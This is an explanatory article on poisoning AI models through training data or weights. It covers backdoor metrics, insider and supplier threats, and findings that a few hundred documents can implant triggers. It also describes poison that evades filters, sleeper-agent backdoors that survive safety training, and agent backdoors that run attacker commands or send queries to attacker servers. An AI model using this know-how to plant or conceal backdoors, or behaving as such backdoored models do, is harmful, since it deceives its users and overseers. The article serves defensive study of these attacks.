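# Model poisoning: why it often goes undetected, and how insiders and outsiders use it to steal data, steer outputs or sabotage them

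## What model poisoning is and who is in a position to do it

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model through its training data, training process or weights, so that the model later serves the attacker's purposes. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. A large language model has billions of them, which are set during training. Anyone who can influence the training, or overwrite the weights afterwards, can therefore affect how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

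Data poisoning works only by adding or altering training data, while weight tampering changes the stored parameters directly. The field has not settled on whether "model poisoning" covers both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, reserves the term for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters, and treats data poisoning as a separate kind. The wider sense, which includes both, is more useful for studying what happens once a corrupted model is in use, because the people who rely on it usually cannot tell whether the attacker changed the training data or the weights.

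### How a language model is made, and where poison can enter

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No developer can write or read that much text, so developers scrape it from wherever they can. An attacker at this stage only has to publish something that a scraper will collect. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain on the list and change what it serves.

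A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with fine-tuning on prompts paired with ideal answers. These datasets are small and carefully made compared with the web, so each example carries more weight. An attacker can poison this stage by contributing examples or by supplying the dataset.

Preference training comes next. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A corrupted comparison therefore distorts the reward model, which in turn distorts the assistant. Researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues used poisoned preference data to plant a universal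 jailbreak, a word that gets any request containing it past the model's safety training. Developers also train on ratings from ordinary users. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, that attackers could prompt a model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

The finished model is a file that people copy, store, download and often fine-tune again. Anyone with write access to the location where it is stored can replace it with another model.

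At deployment, a company adds standing instructions, connects the model to documents and, increasingly, runs it as an agent, which is software that repeatedly prompts the model, carries out the action it selects (such as sending an email or running a program) and feeds back the result. Deployment normally doesn't change the weights, so little poison enters at this stage unless the developer uses conversations in the next round of training. But a poisoned model can do more harm as an agent than as a chatbot, because it can act on its bad answers.

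### Backdoors, and how to measure them

Poisoning can affect everything a model does, or it can add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or situation that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the model then does for the attacker.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a backdoor using a function V that assigns every possible input x either 0 or 1. A backdoored model behaves like a normal model when V(x) = 0 and produces the attacker's output when V(x) = 1. V can check for something as simple as one rare token, or for a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words. A defender can block a single token once it is known, but cannot block the endless supply of new inputs that satisfy one of these broader conditions.

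Real models follow V imperfectly, so Kaneko attaches two error rates to the definition:

- ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to fire.
- ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires anyway.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model carries out the payload, and it equals 1 − ε₁. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does on inputs without the trigger, and it means little unless it is compared with the score of an honestly trained model.

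Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant for customer support, and an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes it send customers to a fake refund page when they mention a particular product. Testers who happen to know the trigger try 1,000 ordinary messages and 100 triggered ones. The fake page appears in 92 of the 100 triggered conversations, so the attack success rate is 92% and ε₁ is 8%. The assistant handles 941 of the ordinary messages correctly, a clean performance of 94.1%, while the same assistant without the backdoor handles 944. The fake page also appears in 2 of the ordinary conversations, so ε₀ is 0.2%.

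Testers who did not know the trigger would have only the 1,000 ordinary messages. The standard error of a score near 94% on a sample that size is about 0.75 percentage points, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The two stray links would be the only evidence, and someone would have to read the conversations to find them.

An attacker needs both numbers to be good. An assistant that sent every customer to the fake page would have an attack success rate of 100%, but it would be useless as a backdoor because the shop would quickly notice.

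### BadNets

Poisoning attacks predate backdoors. Researchers showed in 2006 that they could corrupt a system that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 that they could do the same to spam filters, but those attacks made the whole system worse and so tended to be noticeable. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described what Vassilev and colleagues count as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues added altered images with false labels to the training set of a network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's. In one version, meant to make the network read each marked digit as the next one up, the attack worked on more than 99% of marked images. They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit whenever it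 bore a small sticker. Across three different stickers, the attack worked on 90 to 94% of stop signs, while average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. When they retrained one of the poisoned detectors on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might, its accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it. The same sticker lowered a retrained unpoisoned detector's accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. These were small image classifiers, and the damage after retraining was modest, but language models can also be poisoned so that they perform normally except when a trigger is present.

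### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

What an attacker can do depends mostly on what they can write to.

An outsider has no authorised access to a developer's data, training code or weights. In the weakest position, an outsider can only place data on web pages, in public code repositories or in user feedback, where a developer may pick it up. This costs little money and needs no break-in. But the outsider cannot control what happens to the data, and does not know whether it will pass the developer's filters, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will then have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

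A supplier is also outside the developer's organisation but provides something that others take in whole, such as a dataset or a trained model. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a trainer the design of a network, gets back its parameters, and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private test set clears a threshold. The trainer may add poisoned examples, change the training settings or set the parameters by hand. A model supplier can therefore change almost anything about the model before delivery but nothing afterwards, when the customer may fine-tune it or wrap it in other software. Someone who supplies only a dataset has less control, because the buyer decides what other data to add and how to train the model.

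Insiders have authorised access to data, code or weights. Banerjee and Aarne argue that most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires an insider, who can study the filters and write examples to pass them. They also suspect, plausibly but without measurements, that developers vet this data less strictly than web text. An intruder with stolen credentials can do much of what an insider can, and a foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider.

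An attacker with access to the weights can use methods that access to the training data does not allow. Banerjee and Aarne rank crude tampering as a lesser threat, because weights set to zero or scrambled with noise stand out against the saved checkpoints and loss records that developers keep. That reasoning does not cover a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. To guard against swaps, they recommend checksums and signed checkpoints. A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since it was signed, so it does not protect against poison that was already there.

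Kaneko's theorem gives another reason to separate the routes. If the trigger condition reaches a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender can reconstruct the condition by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. This requires the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and in practice the hard part is getting those examples. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who writes the condition straight into the weights or controls the randomness of training.

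### What attackers want

Computer security sorts harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the aims of poisoning fit these categories fairly well. A payload that passes a user's documents or passwords to the attacker breaches confidentiality, while one that tilts a recommendation or approves a fraudulent payment breaches integrity. Poisoning that makes the model slow, unreliable or useless attacks availability. Vassilev and colleagues use the same categories but call confidentiality "privacy". For generative AI they add misuse, which means attempts to get past the limits a developer has put on a model. Their index lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, which makes sense because a backdoor is a mechanism that can carry almost any payload.

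*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the ranked list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), classes data poisoning simply as an integrity attack. The two views are compatible. Every poisoning damages the model's integrity, because someone has secretly changed the model, and the attacker can then use it against any of the three.

Banerjee and Aarne instead distinguish model sabotage, which degrades what the model can do, from model subversion, in which the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. They count as subversion a uniform political slant, backdoors, and secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests and which, in their account, need no specific trigger. The distinction is useful largely because it tracks how easily a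 developer would notice the attack. Lost capability shows up on benchmarks, and a constant slant shows up when evaluators ask enough political questions, but a backdoor can stay dormant through both kinds of test. A backdoor that makes the model fail for one chosen customer is hard to classify because it has the aim of sabotage and the concealment of subversion.

### Prompt injection and infected files

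Two other attacks are often grouped with model poisoning. One is prompt injection, in which text in the model's input changes its behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The text may come from the user or from a web page or email that the model reads. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and it works even on a model that has not been poisoned. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, adds that the effect of an injection typically ends with the session, while poison persists across users until someone cleans the data or retrains the model.

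Persistence alone is not a reliable test, though. An attacker who plants a document in the store that an assistant searches can affect every user for months. Vectra AI counts this as data poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection. The model is poisoned if it would still behave badly after someone copied its weights to a clean machine without the documents. Otherwise, the documents were only misleading it.

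Hiding malware in a model file is not model poisoning either. Some file formats allow a model package to run code on loading, and an attacker can hide a malicious program there. This happened in May 2026 with a package that had reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The program runs when the victim opens the file, before the model has answered anything, and the model's weights may be entirely sound. Malware scanners have a chance of finding such a program because they look for harmful code, whereas a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers.

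OWASP's categories overlap here. Its 2025 entry on poisoning mentions infected model files, and its 2026 entry, as quoted by Vectra AI, covers corruption by an "unsafe process" as well as by an adversary, so it includes accidents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, supply chain fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. Those ranks are a poor guide to how often each attack happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP acknowledges prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone; practitioners put it first because they spend so much effort defending against it.

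## Why poisoned data goes unnoticed among the training data

Catching poisoned data takes the least work before anyone trains on it, but reviewers can easily miss it. In pretraining data, poisoned examples can be so rare that no reviewer ever sees one. Post-training datasets are small enough to search, but the poisoned examples in them may look just like good ones.

### How few documents are enough

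Researchers used to measure pretraining poison as a share of the training text. By that measure, large models looked hard to poison, because an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to make up 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs a share of the text or only a fixed number of documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

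Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To vary the amount of data independently of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

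Souly and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or fewer than two tokens in a million, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

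The same pattern appeared with other payloads. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to the attack's success. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the German backdoor's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

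Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the Llama results in which the attack's success depends only weakly on the amount of clean data. With n examples in the dataset, β of them poisoned, the attack success rate is roughly 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β). For a given success rate, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four. They warn that other equations would fit the same range, so the curve is no guide to much larger datasets.

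The figure of 250 documents is much less general than the pattern behind it. Gibberish is about the simplest payload there is, 13 billion parameters is small for a current model, and the experiment stopped at the end of pretraining. When Souly and colleagues imitated safety training on their German backdoors, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost removed the one in Pythia. More demanding payloads also take more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, and the success rate with 250 documents was zero at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents fine-tuned to make hidden tool calls, covers 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather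 than their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when poison made up about half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

For at least one kind of attack, the share of poisoned data does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a liking for a chosen subject that needed no trigger. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which is the same share. A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it teaches the model nothing about the trigger, whereas every clean answer counteracts a change in the model's general attitudes. If so, adding clean data weakens such a liking but does little to a backdoor that relies on a trigger.

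### Larger models

Souly and colleagues mostly raised model size and clean data together. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another contained hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and a third planted a backdoor that made the models put a security flaw into code when the prompt gave a certain year. A grading model scored the models' behaviour from 0 to 1.

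Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. In the trend fitted after five passes over the data, a model ten times the size scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on the code backdoor. The last increase could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the evidence is weaker for the only backdoor of the three. In one family, Gemma-2, larger versions were less susceptible, and excluding it makes the code result statistically significant too.

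Smaller studies also suggest that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned samples produced more than twice the error rate in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and performed slightly better on clean inputs.

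The lowest share of poisoned data that Bowen and colleagues tested, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the share Souly and colleagues used for their largest models. The ranges don't overlap, but the results are compatible. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could offset the extra clean text they are trained on, and the number of poisoned examples an attack needs would stay about constant.

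### What a reader would find

A developer could draw documents at random and have people read them. If a fraction p of the documents is poisoned, each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − p, so the chance that a review of n documents meets any poison is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose 250 of the 250 million documents in a training set are poisoned. A training set of that size is about right for a 13-billion-parameter model if documents average 1,000 tokens. One document in a million is then poisoned, so a person who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of encountering a poisoned one. An even chance requires reading about 693,000 documents, and a 95% chance about 3 million. At a minute each, 3 million documents would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years for one full-time reader.

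A rich company could pay for that. But the number of poisoned documents doesn't have to grow with the corpus. If a corpus of 11 trillion tokens contained 250 poisoned documents, again at 1,000 tokens per document, the same 95% chance would require reading about 130 million documents. Nobody has shown that 250 would still be enough at that size. Readers must also recognise the poison. If they notice only one poisoned document in ten, they have to read ten times as many documents.

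Fine-tuning datasets can be small enough for a reviewer to come across poisoned examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 90 poisoned examples among 100,000 were enough for the German backdoor. At that rate, a reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one after reading about 3,300 examples, which takes less than two weeks. The attack may still go unnoticed because the reviewer may see nothing wrong with a poisoned example.

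### Poison with nothing objectionable in it

Safety filters look for objectionable content, such as abuse, malicious code or instructions for a crime, but an attacker can poison a model without any. In what researchers call clean-label poisoning, every added example is correctly labeled. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose ambiguous cases belong half to class A and half to class B. An attacker adds many more ambiguous cases that all truly belong to A, and the model learns that ambiguous cases are nearly always A.

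One-sided commentary does the same to a language model. Bowen and colleagues sent their Biden examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the resulting version of GPT-4o mini but allowed those of GPT-4o and GPT-4, which both reached almost the maximum bias score. This scenario doesn't require an attacker, since careless selection of articles would have the same effect.

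Harmless text can carry a harmful backdoor. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. The attacker plants it using only innocent questions and answers, which are meant to get past safety classifiers. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a filter that checks samples one at a time cannot stop an attack whose samples are each benign, because the information is in the pattern across them.

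#### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning.

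In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with three open models. They collected 30,000 completions from each teacher, trained a student on 10,000 that passed the filter, and compared it with a control student whose data came from a teacher without the trait. They measured how often each student named the target when asked for a favourite. The largest effects involved politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a Trump-loving teacher.

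They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the number lists of a teacher model that favored pandas from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A stronger classifier might do better, but a human reader could not tell the lists apart.

The effect is erratic, which makes it less useful to attackers. Some students of the Qwen teachers became *less* likely to name the target animal. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral8B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA causes the effect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, and van der Weijden and colleagues used it. The original work also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so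 it may use LoRA too. The effect also tends to vanish when the teacher and student are different models, and few attackers can get a modified copy of the model their victim is about to train.

Draganov and colleagues got around that last restriction. They instructed teacher models to favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom while writing short answers to ordinary instructions, then used two filters to remove every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. The researchers trained four different models on it and asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. The preference transferred between different companies' models in nearly all combinations, while models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

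The researchers then tried eleven defences on the data. One was a language model that was given the target, the method and examples of the slant. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples. A less informed version of the same filter flagged 7.8% of clean samples, so flags at this rate barely help to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. After the informed filter was applied, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of answers, compared with 80% after a random tenth of the data was deleted.

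In the main experiments, the poisoned teacher model generated the entire dataset, so the threat comes mainly from a supplier. Someone who can slip in only a few examples would achieve much less. The samples looked harmless to the researchers, but they didn't test human reviewers.

#### Behaviour that the model infers

A model can also learn something that no training example states. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which a model learns the hidden behaviour by generalising from its training examples instead of memorising it. In related experiments, training a model on facts about Hitler led it to adopt his persona. Each fact can be harmless on its own, so a filter that checks them one at a time can miss them all.

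Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two of Betley's datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. The language model, again given a full description of the attack, flagged every poisoned sample in both. A filter that compares word frequencies with those of a clean dataset caught all of the Hitler samples but none of the Israeli dish samples. In a reconstruction of the attack by Davies and colleagues, a judge that had been told about the attack removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. These attacks go unnoticed only when the defender doesn't know what to look for. Most defenders don't, and would have to guess the subject before they could describe it to the filter. Draganov and colleagues' own poisoned data is harder to detect, because describing the attack to the filter didn't help.

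### What filtering achieves

Filters work well on poisoned samples that look visibly odd. On a standard benchmark attack that inserts a strange word into its examples, Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter caught every poisoned sample with no false alarms. The language model also caught every one, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean samples. Neither method required advance knowledge of the attack.

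Ordinary quality filters also remove much of the poison by accident. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated the insertion of poisoned comments into copies of real web pages and ran the pages through the open pipeline behind the Dolma 3 dataset. Among pages where the comment survived text extraction, 28.8% passed the rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, leaving 5.5%. Pages with their natural comments survived 7.2% of the time, so the filters discard most of the web whether or not it is poisoned. An attacker can make up for the losses by posting more comments. Counting pages that take no comments, about 0.13% of crawled pages would carry the poison into the training set.

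Hu and colleagues point out that a filter against such small quantities needs near-perfect recall, meaning that it must catch nearly all of the poison. If 100 surviving documents are too few for the gibberish backdoor, as the results of Souly and colleagues suggest, a filter that catches 60% defeats an attacker who places 250. The filter must catch 96% to stop an attacker who places 2,500, and 99.6% to stop one who places 25,000.

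False alarms matter less at this stage, because losing 1% of the training text does a model little harm. A filter that discards 1% of 250 million documents removes 2.5 million, and even if those include all 250 poisoned ones, only 0.01% of the discarded documents are poisoned. Nobody can investigate 2.5 million documents, so the developer would defeat the attack without learning that there had been one.

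### Rewriting the data

A developer can avoid judging each example by having another language model rewrite them all, in the hope that this removes triggers and payloads. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Their method also gives the rewriting model a few safe examples similar to the text it is rewriting.

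| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Total time in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with safe examples | before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | during training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | when the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting did best on average, though CleanGen, which screens output as the model produces it, narrowly beat it on one of the four models. If a backdoor still works on 30.7% of triggered prompts, an attacker who can try the trigger several times would probably succeed.

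The 38.5% overhead applies to fine-tuning with five passes over the data. The rewriting took 1.1 minutes and the undefended training took 4.4, or about 0.9 minutes per pass. Pretraining often makes a single pass, and at those rates the rewriting would take longer than the training.

Rewriting a text also preserves its meaning, including any poison in that meaning. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in poison meant to change a model's beliefs. Draganov and colleagues had a model paraphrase every answer in their datasets, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 60% of its answers. They call the reductions marginal, which slightly understates them. In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets, though the rate rose for the United Kingdom.

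### Knowing where the data came from

Provenance records state where each document came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. They can help even when the poisoned data doesn't look suspicious. A developer can use them to give less weight to anonymous sources. After learning of an attack, the developer can also find everything else from the same supplier and retrain without it.

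Graf and colleagues propose removing user comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They detected comment sections on only 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined, so a developer would lose little text this way. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. They report no measured results for these proposals, so the provenance approach can't be compared with the 30.7% for rewriting.

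A useful record for model-written text would include which model wrote it and under what instructions. A buyer would need this information to guard against subliminal learning, because the text itself may show no sign of it. However, a supplier can falsify the record, so a developer is safer generating the data in-house than buying it with a certificate. Provenance records help least against insiders, because their data already comes from an approved source.

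## Why later training often leaves the poison in place

Poison that gets past the filters usually enters a model early, before several more stages of training, and a company that downloads the finished model may train it again on its own data. Later training on clean data sometimes removes the poison, but often it doesn't, because training changes a model in response to what the model does on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the model doesn't produce the payload, so there is no bad behaviour for the training to correct.

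### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors and then tried to train them away. One backdoor made the model insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year, and another made it print a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker. Both could survive standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on well-behaved examples was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

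Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. They searched for prompts that produced the hostile sentence without the trigger. Training on those prompts taught the model to recognise the trigger more exactly, so it stopped printing the sentence in response to them, but the real trigger still worked as well as before. The developer would have seen only that the bad behaviour had disappeared from every test prompt.

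Ordinary clean data can have a similar effect. When Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor in Pythia, the model at first also switched language on some phrases that resembled the trigger. As clean pretraining continued, these mistaken switches soon stopped, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples that produced no backdoor by itself produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the model can't learn from the poisoned examples alone which of their features goes with the bad behaviour, but it can when it also trains on clean examples that lack only the trigger.

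The main weakness of *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about real attacks is that it assumes the attacker controls fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues did all their poisoning after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An insider or a model supplier could do that, but someone who can only publish web pages could not, and their poison has to survive more training.

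### From web text to a working agent

Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison into the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave the models clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger made the models write gibberish, in some cases on every triggered prompt, and another made them repeat confidential instructions. The third attack needed no trigger and made the models favor certain products and false claims. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens, was poisoned.

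Safety training apparently overwrote the fourth attack, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, in contrast to what Hubinger and colleagues had found. But the trigger still affected the models, which often responded to it with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated payload, so safety training might not remove the same backdoor from a more capable model.

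Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from an attacker's server. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that write commands for a computer's terminal. The main trigger for the malicious command was a file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's staff might type without any prompting from the attacker.

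The first four results columns show the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the payload. The last column shows the share of single attempts that contained it.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
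| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much more effective. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format of users' requests. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer those requests with commands, and the association it learned in pretraining then shows in its answers. The two later stages had little effect on the backdoor.

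The attack's success rate also rose steeply with model size, which suggests that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The exact percentages are less certain than the trend, because each is an average of three training runs that differed widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. All three models are small by current standards, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

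#### What 32 attempts do to the figure

The 92.7% result counts a prompt as a success if a single attempt out of 32 produced the command. Judged one attempt at a time, the largest model's rate was 50.9%, and the smaller models' rates fell much further. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate over 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^32.

For the middle model, p = 10.9% would give 97.5% if attempts were independent, but the measured rate was 51.9%. So the successes must have been clustered, with some prompts and training runs producing the command repeatedly and others rarely or never.

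The higher figure is the better guide when the agent encounters the trigger often, as in a company where hundreds of staff use it every day, because the attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. The single-attempt figure applies to a single request from one chosen person. It is also the figure to compare with other studies, which usually score one answer per prompt.

#### Rare triggers and clean prompts

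A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger than the file paths did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 10.5% of prompts over 32 attempts and on 1.8% of single attempts. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is natural, whereas the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks from which Hu and colleagues had removed anything resembling a download or installation. Unpoisoned models never produced the command on either set of prompts, so the poison was necessary in both cases.

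With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string still worked at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, but in only 0.07% of single attempts. These figures come from one training run.

The fully trained agents almost never produced the payload on clean prompts. The rate was 0.0% on a standard set of terminal requests and at most 0.06% on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Neither set included software setup requests with another company's path, so it is less clear how precisely the models had learned the company name.

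The form of the poison also mattered. The results above come from documents that stated the association between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the largest model's final rate over 32 attempts was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but don't correct a mistaken belief about the world. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the general pattern, since the clean data contained many replies and nothing that contradicted the belief.

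### When training rewards the hidden behaviour

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the later training did little to encourage or discourage the payload. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a payload. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted behaviour that was almost absent before reinforcement learning and common afterwards, although the attacker had no access to the training questions, the reward or the training program.

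Researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to send a user's question to a server run by the attacker and build an answer from the server's reply, which was correct. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this on 0–0.2% of inputs. Clean reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in the training set, and to 13–30% on held-out questions from other datasets.

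The training method samples several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, not on how the model found it. Answers obtained from the server were usually correct, so they scored better than the model's unaided attempts. Each update made these answers more common, so the next update had more of them to reinforce. In one run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%.

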